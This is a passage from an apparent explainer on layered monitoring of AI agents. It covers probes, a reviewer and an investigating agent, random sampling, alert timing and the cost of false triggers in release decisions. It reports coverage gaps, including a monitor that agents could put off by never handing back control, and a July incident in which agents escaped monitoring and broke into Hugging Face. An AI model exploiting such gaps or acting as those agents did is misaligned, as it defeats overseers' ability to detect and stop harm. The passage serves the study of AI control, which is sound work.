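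- If the reviewer is suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's earlier transcripts and run code in an isolated environment.
- For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcripts with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones can pause the work automatically.

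The cheap first layer saves a lot of computing power. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) explains that a separate monitor about as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of running that model. Probes add almost nothing to that cost because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. In the work it summarises, adding probes to a classifier reduced both cost and errors, but the task was to detect misuse by people, not misalignment.

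Activity that the probes miss would otherwise never reach the later layers, so OpenAI sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the reviewer. It does this partly because it is still studying whether probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. An agent that misbehaved once without triggering the probes would have a 5% chance of having that episode reviewed, and after 59 such episodes the chance that at least one had been reviewed would be 95%. Internal Codex traffic and training runs for the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, presumably because they would flag most of this traffic and so save little reviewing.

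Gaps in coverage matter as much as the layers themselves. The July break-in began during tests run without OpenAI's misalignment monitors. Diario TI also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed the system as it stood that month. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to act. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses.

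The same approach can lower the cost of false triggers in release decisions, but only if the investigators are very reliable. Suppose that *L* is 10,000*C*, that investigating a trigger costs 0.02*C*, and that the investigators clear 95% of the aligned models they examine and make mistakes unrelated to the detector's. The developer can then lower the threshold to −0.92, where it investigates 82% of aligned models but holds only 4% of them. If it held every model that triggered the detector, it would use a higher threshold and hold 52% of aligned models. If the investigators wrongly clear one misaligned model in 1,000, the risk per model falls from 0.63*C* without investigation to 0.16*C*. If they wrongly clear one in 100, it rises to 1.1*C*. Investigation reduces the risk only if they wrongly clear fewer than about one in 175.

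Deciding whether to pause an agent is different from deciding whether to release a model. A mistaken pause might waste half an hour of one agent's work, so a small probability of harm is enough to justify pausing. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a critical alert is false. It doesn't apply any such rule automatically to whole models. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, flags during training help the company decide whether to continue, change or pause a run, and decisions on training and deployment also draw on experiments, internal use and adversarial tests.

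Both decisions arise when a developer considers releasing a doubtful model under close monitoring instead of holding it. This preserves most of the model's benefits, so a false trigger does little harm. But it protects against a misaligned model only if the monitor detects the harmful behaviour and someone can stop it in time. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through its improved system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A model that could do permanent damage within those 30 minutes would have done it before anyone saw the alert. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied.
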